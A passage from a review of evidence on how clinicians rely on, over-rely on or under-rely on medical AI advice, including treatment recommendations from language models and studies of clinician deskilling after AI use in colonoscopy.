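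The experiments are weaker evidence of irrational behaviour than they seem. In the first experiment, the average participant could compare about 27 treated patients in one group with 17 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Participants also knew nothing else about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the classification may have been reasonable.

That defence doesn't explain why participants rated a useless drug so highly, but the AI's influence may not explain it either. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and the study had no group that saw patients without labels. The gap between the two kinds of patient is firmer evidence of that influence, because only the AI's labels distinguished them.

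The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, participants' attitudes to AI and beliefs about its reliability did not predict how often they treated patients.

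Clinicians who change their minds after seeing AI output are sometimes still thinking for themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their reading of a mammogram. When they changed the rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

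Clinicians may also check less carefully because the tool seems to share responsibility for the decision. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission and omission errors as signs that responsibility has passed inappropriately from the clinician to the algorithm. This is plausible, but neither Rosbach and colleagues nor Vinas and colleagues varied who would be held responsible for a mistake, so their results cannot show how much a sense of shared responsibility matters.

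### When rejecting the advice costs accuracy

If a tool is usually right, clinicians who ignore it can do more harm than those who follow it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), Yi, Chae and colleagues asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the images again with an AI's predictions. The results below are for the main diagnosis, which had three options. "Conflicting advice" means the AI's prediction differed from the doctor's first diagnosis.

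| | 3 professors | 5 senior residents | 5 junior residents | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 79% | 65% | 54% | 64% |
| Right with AI | 90% | 94% | 87% | 90% |
| Followed conflicting advice | 50 of 76 (66%) | 157 of 187 (84%) | 188 of 236 (80%) | 395 of 499 (79%) |
| Right after following it | 96% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Right after rejecting it | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 33 of 104 (32%) |
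| Changed from wrong to right | 48 | 155 | 181 | 384 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15 | 11 | 20 | 46 |

The doctors corrected 384 errors and introduced 46, but the AI's advice could have caused at most 13 of those 46. In the other 33 cases, the AI's prediction matched the doctor's first, correct diagnosis, and the doctor changed to a wrong one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency. If anything, they are closer to under-reliance, because the doctors would have been right if they had followed the AI.

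The published counts let us estimate both reliance shares. Doctors corrected about 85% of their wrong first diagnoses when the advice was right, and kept about 70% of their right ones when the advice was wrong. They abandoned some right diagnoses, but they had far more opportunities to correct wrong ones. The first diagnosis was wrong and the advice right about 445 times, while the reverse happened only about 43 times.

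The tool may do less well in an ordinary clinic. It got 95 of the 100 images right, but the researchers used only images on which two experienced otologists had agreed, which probably excluded the hardest ones. The tool also learned from images labelled in the same way, so its score partly reflects how well it imitates that labelling. And every doctor worked without the tool first, so practice may account for some of the doctors' improvement with it.

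### Senior and junior clinicians

The professors in the ear study rejected conflicting advice more often than the residents did, yet the senior residents ended up more accurate than the professors. The counts don't support attributing this to the professors' stubbornness. The AI was wrong about only five images, so we can estimate how the doctors would have done if they had followed all the advice they rejected. The professors would have been right in 13 to 15 of the 26 cases where they rejected advice, instead of 11. Senior residents would have been right in 10 to 16 of 30, instead of 14, and junior residents in at least 32 of 48, instead of 8. Rejecting advice therefore reduced accuracy mainly among the doctors with the least experience.

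Yi and colleagues suggest that AI advice may have misled even some of the professors, who correctly ruled out both of the main middle ear diseases at first but diagnosed one of them after seeing the AI's prediction. However, wrong advice can explain at most four of the professors' 15 right-to-wrong changes. In the other 11, the AI's prediction matched their original, correct diagnosis.

Experience protects clinicians more when the tool is often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

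More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. But in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners also disregarded correct AI output in nearly 16% of cases, and experts were especially reluctant to trust it. By contrast, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found that more experienced clinicians followed advice more often, though it included only ten people.

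### How often the tool is wrong

Whether more reliance would help depends on the accuracy of both the tool and the clinician. If their mistakes are unrelated, then

errors corrected = tool's accuracy × clinician's error rate × share corrected

right answers lost = tool's error rate × clinician's accuracy × (1 − share kept)

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 patients, using the shares from the ear study (85% corrected and 70% kept).

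| Clinician right alone | Tool right | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 95% | 291 | 10 | +281 |
| 90% | 95% | 81 | 14 | +67 |
| 90% | 75% | 64 | 68 | −4 |
| 90% | 60% | 51 | 108 | −57 |

The first row resembles the ear study. In the third, a specialist who is right 90% of the time gains nothing from a tool that is right 75% of the time, even though the specialist handles advice no worse than before. In practice, clinicians might notice that a tool is poor and follow it less. But the experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that this can be hard to notice, and a tool's mistakes may cluster in the cases that clinicians also find hard.

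A tool's accuracy can also depend on who is using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software was right in 40% to 100% of cases, depending on who held the probe. Biopsy decisions were no more accurate with the software (69.2%) than without it (69.8%).

### Do the remedies work?

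Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether explaining AI advice helps people spot its mistakes, using 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so explanations raised accuracy by about three points on average. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would do net harm only if the AI were wrong in more than 56% of cases. Explanations seem to have made the students more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it, much as explanations with examples did in the study of explanation styles.

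Explanations may work better when they make the advice easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditing that reviews research on human users, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. If so, explanations should help more with a marked clot than with a predicted aneurysm rupture. But they had no effect in the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues.

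According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. There is little evidence that this works for clinicians. In the simulated intensive care study by Festor and colleagues, doctors chose their own doses first and still changed some of them after dangerous advice, so deciding first doesn't fully protect against bad advice. No group saw the advice immediately, so the study can't show whether deciding first helped. Deciding first could also make clinicians more likely to stick with a wrong answer.

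Another option is to warn users that the tool makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The participants were 175 university students who sorted coloured tissue samples while pretending to be clinicians, so the result may not apply to doctors who use a tool every day.

A more drastic remedy is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 US hospital clinicians, who judged patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids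 for chronic lung disease.

Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of two groups. One group saw every prediction. The other saw a message in place of each prediction that was likely wrong, saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong.

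| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. Or the predictions that remained visible may have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. Either way, the result resembles an error of omission. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a needed treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than giving an unnecessary one.

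The overall benefit is less certain than the title suggests. The researchers compared each AI group with decisions made without AI, but they report no direct test of the difference between 50% and 55%. They also chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the known diagnoses, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real tool would have to use its own uncertainty estimates, and would probably hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

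Familiarity with decision support may help. Clinicians who had used it before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments under selective silence than without AI, compared with 13 points more for those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

Showing confidence scores is a milder alternative to withholding predictions, because clinicians still see the prediction but can give it less weight. In the trial, clinicians who saw every prediction saw it as a score from 0 to 100, yet wrong predictions still reduced their accuracy by 12 points. They might have done even worse with plain yes-or-no predictions, so this doesn't prove that scores are useless. But scores can help only if wrong predictions tend to have less extreme scores than right ones, and clinicians notice the difference.

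Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether a tool's advice is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool than without it, but their confidence did not track whether its suggestion was right.

### From diagnosis to treatment

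Wrong diagnostic advice can easily lead to the wrong treatment. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of 50 general practitioners assessing skin lesions, wrong AI output reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, even though the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Findings about diagnosis probably apply best to treatment decisions when the treatment follows almost automatically from the diagnosis, as it did for the patients with respiratory failure.

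When several treatments are reasonable, clinicians seem less willing to follow advice. The ear doctors accepted 79% of conflicting recommendations, while only 27% of physicians' decisions in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues matched the software's single recommended plan. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the sepsis physicians had at least 14 plans to choose from and some would have chosen the recommended one anyway. Still, clinicians have opinions about treatments that they wouldn't have about an unfamiliar image. One radiotherapy specialist in the study by Niraula and colleagues refused every change to the lung doses because trials had found no benefit from higher doses. Diagnostic studies may therefore overstate how often specialists would follow bad advice about treatment.

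But bad treatment advice is harder to detect afterwards, because nobody learns whether a repaired aneurysm would have ruptured. The doctors who rated a useless drug as effective could at least see what happened to the patients they left untreated. If surgeons repair nearly every aneurysm that scores high on a weakness map, few will be left untreated to show how often such aneurysms rupture.

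## Language models as advisers on treatment

The tools described so far each do a narrow task, such as scoring an aneurysm wall or marking a clot. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about almost any patient. It can propose a whole plan of tests, referrals and treatments, so it could shift many decisions at once.

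### Agreement with a specialist team

Researchers often test language models by comparing their recommendations with decisions that a team of specialists has already made. *Improving large language models accuracy for aortic stenosis treatment* (2025) did this for 231 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. For each patient, a team of heart specialists had chosen open surgery to replace the valve, replacement through a catheter, or medical treatment alone. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, a standard summary of each patient. GPT-4o matched the team's choice for 73% of patients with the simplest kind of prompt and 94% with a prompt that guided it through several lines of reasoning. The second prompt was the best of 16 tested, and a prompt selected this way usually does somewhat worse on new patients.

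*Comparing AI-Driven and Heart Team Decision-Making in Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease* (2025) found lower agreement for 137 patients at an Italian centre who had narrowings in several heart arteries. The choice was between bypass surgery and opening the arteries from inside, usually with stents, which is similar to the choice for blocked leg arteries.

| Team's choice | GPT-4o chose bypass | GPT-4o chose stents | Agreement |
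|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass (74 patients) | 61 | 13 | 82% |
| Stents (63 patients) | 35 | 28 | 44% |
| All 137 | 96 | 41 | 65% |

GPT-4o agreed with the team on 65% of patients, which is not impressive, because recommending bypass for everyone would have matched the team on 54%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. GPT-4o recommended bypass for 70% of patients and the team for 54%. The researchers attribute this difference to the medical literature, which has mostly favoured bypass. That is plausible, but the team also knew things that the summaries left out, such as fine details of the scans and which procedures the hospital did well. Some of the 48 disagreements may therefore reflect local habits rather than mistakes by the model. An earlier study of the same choice found 82% agreement with an older model, GPT-4, so the prompt, the patients and the team may matter as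 much as the model.

None of these specialists saw the model's advice, so the results don't show how it would have changed their decisions. If the Italian team had adopted all of GPT-4o's recommendations, its bypass rate would have risen from 54% to 70%. If the team had accepted a quarter of the conflicting advice in each direction, the rate would have risen to 58%, and if it had accepted none, the rate would have stayed at 54%. Agreement between the model and the team's original decisions is 65% in all three cases.

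Concordance is also a poor measure of agreement between colleagues. Individual specialists in Lugano matched their own team's decision only 71% of the time. A model that reliably predicted the team's decision could bring these specialists' decisions closer together, but only if they followed it.

These scores are also out of date because OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with newer models. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that language models' agreement with US recommendations on preventive care had improved markedly in newer models and depended on the prompt. The 65% and 94% are best read as results for one 2024 model with particular prompts.

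### Which way the advice leans

A study in *NEJM AI* compared care plans written by language models with those of doctors who had seen the patients. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*, the researchers gave 20 general-purpose models 200 anonymous notes from outpatient clinics and emergency departments, and priced the plans at 2026 Medicare rates. The models' plans cost $314 per visit on average, 3.2 times the $97 for the doctors' plans. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599.

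Tests accounted for about $105 of the $217 difference and referrals to specialists for about $111, according to Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи*. TechTarget, however, attributes the difference mainly to tests. These figures exclude medicines, which the models also recommended more often. Physicians ordered no tests for about two-thirds of the patients, and the models added tests for 45% to 79% of those patients, depending on the model. Many of these were routine blood tests, such as a cholesterol panel or a thyroid test.

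Some of the extra care was justified. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had omitted. The comparison also made it easier for physicians to decide against a test, because they could examine the patient and ask questions first. A model with only the note may recommend a test to find out what the physician had already learned.

A Dartmouth study of messages from patients found a similar difference, according to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026). Six models drafted replies after training on more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. Clinicians usually asked when a pain had started or how bad it was, but the models tended to go straight to a diagnosis and suggest treatment.

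Models were much more restrained in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* study based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against unnecessary care. The Russian-language report *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) gives an example. A young man whose back hurts after he moves furniture does not need a spinal scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and has new back pain at night may need one. Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judged 225 such cases three times each, giving 4,050 answers. They recommended care in 5.4% of the cases that did not need it and advised against it in 0.6% of the cases that did.

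Two tests account for most of the unnecessary care. The JC reported that the models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary ultrasound scan in 42.8% of answers about small thyroid nodules found by chance. If the researchers divided the cases equally among the 15 recommendations, these two tests contributed about 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points, and the other 13 recommendations averaged below 1%.

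The thyroid result partly reflects a disagreement between the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology about examining nodules smaller than 1 cm. A model can follow one organization's advice and be wrong according to the other. Models also differed widely in the same disputed situations, with one recommending the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time.

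The two studies probably got different results because they set different tasks. Each *Annals* case concerned one well-known example of overuse, whereas the models in the cost study wrote a complete plan and could add anything to it. A model that correctly advises against a back scan might still add a blood test and a referral. The *Annals* study also used another AI system to mark the answers first, although doctors then checked the results. It did not test whether the models would change their advice if a worried patient insisted on a scan.

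Asking a model for cheaper plans helps, but in the cost study even the most frugal prompt produced plans that cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians'. A safety study by researchers at Stanford and Harvard suggests that pushing for even cheaper plans could do harm. The researchers tested 31 models on 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Omissions, such as failing to order an essential blood test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'*. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to be more cautious about recommending things, its advice became less safe. GPT-5, which was more restrained to begin with, gave safer advice when told to recommend more.

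A model can recommend too many tests and still omit the one that matters. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most models recommended unnecessary escalation of care more often than physicians did. Qwen2.5-32B did so less than several other models, but it made substantially more harmful errors when the researchers altered some of the cases. The amount of care a model recommends is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

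### The same model or different models

As with measurement software, hospitals that use different models could make different decisions about similar patients. Suppose 40% of doctors at each of two hospitals would order an ultrasound scan for a patient with a small thyroid nodule. Hospital A then adopts a model that advises against the scan, and hospital B adopts one that recommends it. At each hospital, 80% of doctors follow the advice and the rest decide as before. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen doctors would agree on whether to scan this patient.

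| | No model | Different models | Both use hospital A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors at A ordering the scan | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| Doctors at B ordering the scan | 40% | 88% | 8% |
| Agreement between two doctors at A | 52% | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement between two doctors at B | 52% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between a doctor at A and one at B | 52% | 18% | 85% |

If the two hospitals used different models, each would find that its own doctors had become much more consistent. But a patient who saw one doctor at each hospital would get opposite answers 82% of the time, up from 48% without a model. A study would have to cover both hospitals to detect this increase.

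Doctors who use the same model may not get the same advice. In the aortic valve study, the researchers asked GPT-4o about each patient 40 times with every prompt. Some of the answers must have differed, because combining them made the model more accurate. The coronary study also cites evidence that advice changes with small differences in wording, with whether the user claims to be a doctor, and between free and paid versions. Doctors would probably converge more at a hospital whose software sends the same prompt for every patient than at one where they type their own questions.

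For some decisions, though, models almost always make the same recommendation. In a study in *Nature Health*, five models recommended drug products for invented patients, with the disease and active ingredient fixed. La Voce di Venezia's *LLM favoriscono farmaci di marca più visibili online* reported that an average of 5.5 approved products contained each ingredient, but the most popular one received 97.5% of first-choice recommendations. Two doctors who took the first suggestion from the same model would therefore name the same product at least 95% of the time on average.

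This uniformity came with a shift towards branded products that were easy to find online and away from those doctors prescribe most. In a simulation where US purchases followed the models' recommendations, yearly costs for drugs with complete price data rose by about $55.6 million, roughly an elevenfold increase, though few doctors would follow a model so completely. Prompts asking for cheaper drugs moved the recommendations towards generics, but the recommendations were still concentrated on a few products. Whoever writes the prompt for a shared model could therefore change what many doctors prescribe without making their prescriptions any less uniform.

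Sharing a model also makes doctors' mistakes coincide. If two doctors are each wrong about a share e of patients, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

Suppose two doctors are each wrong about 5% of patients. If their errors are unrelated (r = 0), both will be wrong about two or three patients in 1,000. If they follow the same model's advice completely and it gives both the same answer (r = 1), both will be wrong about 50 in 1,000. Each doctor makes as many mistakes as before, but a second opinion from the other no longer catches any of them.

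Using models from different companies should reduce this correlation, and some evidence suggests that it does. In the Stanford and Harvard study, a second model reviewed the first one's answer, and a third reviewed the second's. The resulting advice was about 8% safer than a single model's, and combining models from different companies worked better than combining similar ones. Part of the improvement may come simply from checking the answer again. Different companies' models are also trained on much of the same medical literature, so their errors will not be independent. If old trials have biased all of them toward bypass surgery, a second model will not correct that bias.

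### When clinicians see the advice

The experiments above tested models on their own. Clinicians may ignore the extra tests a model recommends, or follow its advice even when it is wrong, so researchers also need to observe how clinicians respond.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which hospital teaching staff in internal medicine rated consultation advice written by AI as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. If that result holds more widely, labelling advice as AI-generated will not make doctors much more careful with it. The similar adoption rates don't show whether the doctors relied on the advice appropriately, since they could have been equally careful or equally uncritical with both sources.

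Language models can improve written plans for invented or past patients. In a trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 92 physicians worked through five complex cases based on real patients. Those with GPT-4 and the usual references scored significantly better than those with only the references.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a more specialised system, MedGPT Clinical Explorer, in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. A panel of 20 senior doctors first wrote requirements for treating each of 40 patients, without seeing the system's output. Then 250 physicians from 98 institutions each planned treatment for nine of the patients: three without help, three with a searchable medical reference, and three with the system, which drew on the same reference material. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 100 by how fully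 it met the panel's requirements.

| Who wrote the plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 53.4 |
| Physicians with the searchable reference | 61.1 |
| Physicians with the system | 66.3 |

About three-fifths of the 13-point improvement came with the searchable reference, so a study that compared the system only with no help would have overstated the AI's effect. The system's plans were shorter than those of the physicians who used it but scored 19 points higher. By the panel's standard, the physicians left out a lot of useful advice. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a technology company, and developed the system they were testing.

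Physicians' scores rose most for describing the possible treatments and the conditions for choosing each one. Two physicians could both list surgery and radiotherapy, score well, and still recommend different treatments to the same patient, so the higher scores do not show that physicians agreed more about treatment.

The best evidence from everyday practice is a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Most patients in these clinics see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers assigned 52 officers to use an assistant based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The assistant checked each patient's record as the officer filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers could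 ignore its suggestions.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

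The reversal probably reflects where the patients were treated. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group, and there were other similar imbalances. If the clinics with more AI-group patients also had more failures, the assistant would look worse in the raw percentages than in a comparison within each clinic. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

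Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group's notes (odds ratio about 1.7 for each). But officers could copy the assistant's text into the record, so some notes may have improved more than the care did.

The red alerts are rare evidence of how clinicians handle language model advice with real patients. The experts reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the experts judged that the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

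Since only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, at least 634 of those unjustified choices concerned good advice. Even if all 195 cases of full adherence were among these, officers followed good advice only partly or not at all in at least 439 unjustified choices. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem than over-reliance in this trial. However, the experts were judging from records, and an officer might have had an unrecorded reason, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

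Spending was similar in the two groups for almost every type of medicine, whereas the *NEJM AI* results might suggest that the assistant would make care more expensive. Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient with the assistant, which cost about 4 cents per patient to run. There was no detectable change in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, so they may have chosen cheaper ones. The developers had instructed the assistant to follow Kenyan guidelines, and the officers often disregarded its advice. The same model could therefore affect spending differently in a hospital where it had other instructions and doctors followed its advice more often.

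## Whether clinicians lose skill after working with AI

Most of the experiments on wrong advice lasted only a few sessions, so they could not show how using a tool every day for months or years affects clinicians. Scientific American's *Early results are in—and they’re not good* reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

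"Losing skill" can mean several things. A surgeon who used to measure aneurysms accurately by hand may get worse at it after years of leaving the job to software. This is deskilling in the strict sense, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* attributes to a lack of independent practice. A trainee who has always had the software may never learn to measure by hand. A surgeon who can still measure well may stop doing so and accept the software's figure without forming an independent view.

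AI tools can hide deskilling. Suppose a doctor finds 80% of clots alone and 90% with software. A year later the doctor might find only 70% alone but still 90% with the software, and nobody would notice until the software failed. Researchers therefore have to test doctors without the tool before and after a period of using it. If they test only afterwards, they can't tell whether a doctor lost the skill or never had it. Ideally, they would also follow doctors who never used the tool, because performance can change for other reasons.

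### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

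Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at examinations done without AI in the about three months before the introduction and on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to let doctors get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

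| | Without AI, before its introduction | Without AI, after its introduction | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |
| Found cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) | – |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after adjusting for differences between the patients (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Doctors found advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, as often as before. But these were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

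Much of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, who did about a quarter of the examinations. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, about 40 more examinations would have found an adenoma, about two-thirds of them done by the women. The women's larger fall probably has more to do with their high starting rate than with their sex. Budzyń and colleagues also found the largest falls at the centres with the highest starting rates, and acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

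### Other explanations for the fall

Several researchers questioned whether AI caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. The centres may also have changed how they worked when they introduced the software.

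The doubling in diagnostic examinations is limited evidence of overwork, because the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only these diagnostic examinations. The suspension could also have changed which patients came. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The study adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

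Another reason for caution is that detection was also lower in the examinations with AI, which found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the doctors had any AI. This drop both with and without AI could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had become less attentive and the AI only partly made up for it. Detection rates from similar centres that had no AI in the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

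If AI did weaken doctors' unaided performance, randomised trials may have exaggerated its benefits. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI would have shown detection 2.9 percentage points higher with the software, though that difference could be chance. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors had achieved before the software arrived.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors became less focused and felt less responsible when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried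 that doctors were looking for the AI's markings instead of polyps (growths of any kind on the bowel wall).

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They argue that doctors who can rely on a tool to spot polyps may turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. The study didn't measure those other tasks, so it can't show whether patients gained anything in return. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and said rigorous trials were needed.

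### Studies that found no lasting loss

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for the same effect and did not find it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across, an outcome that can be measured without laboratory tests. Doctors counted as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies.

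| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

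The AI helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps while they used it, but after it was removed they did about as well as they had before. The group's overall rate stayed above its original level mostly because three of the seven doctors, who had started with some of the lowest rates, did very few examinations in the last phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group would have found polyps in about 170 of its last 476 examinations, and it found them in 173. However, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and the doctors might have improved in that time without AI, so the flat result could hide a small loss of skill.

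Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish study may have detected a habit that disappears once doctors stop using the tool. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on AI, since it did not improve their detection rate. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to adenomas that small.

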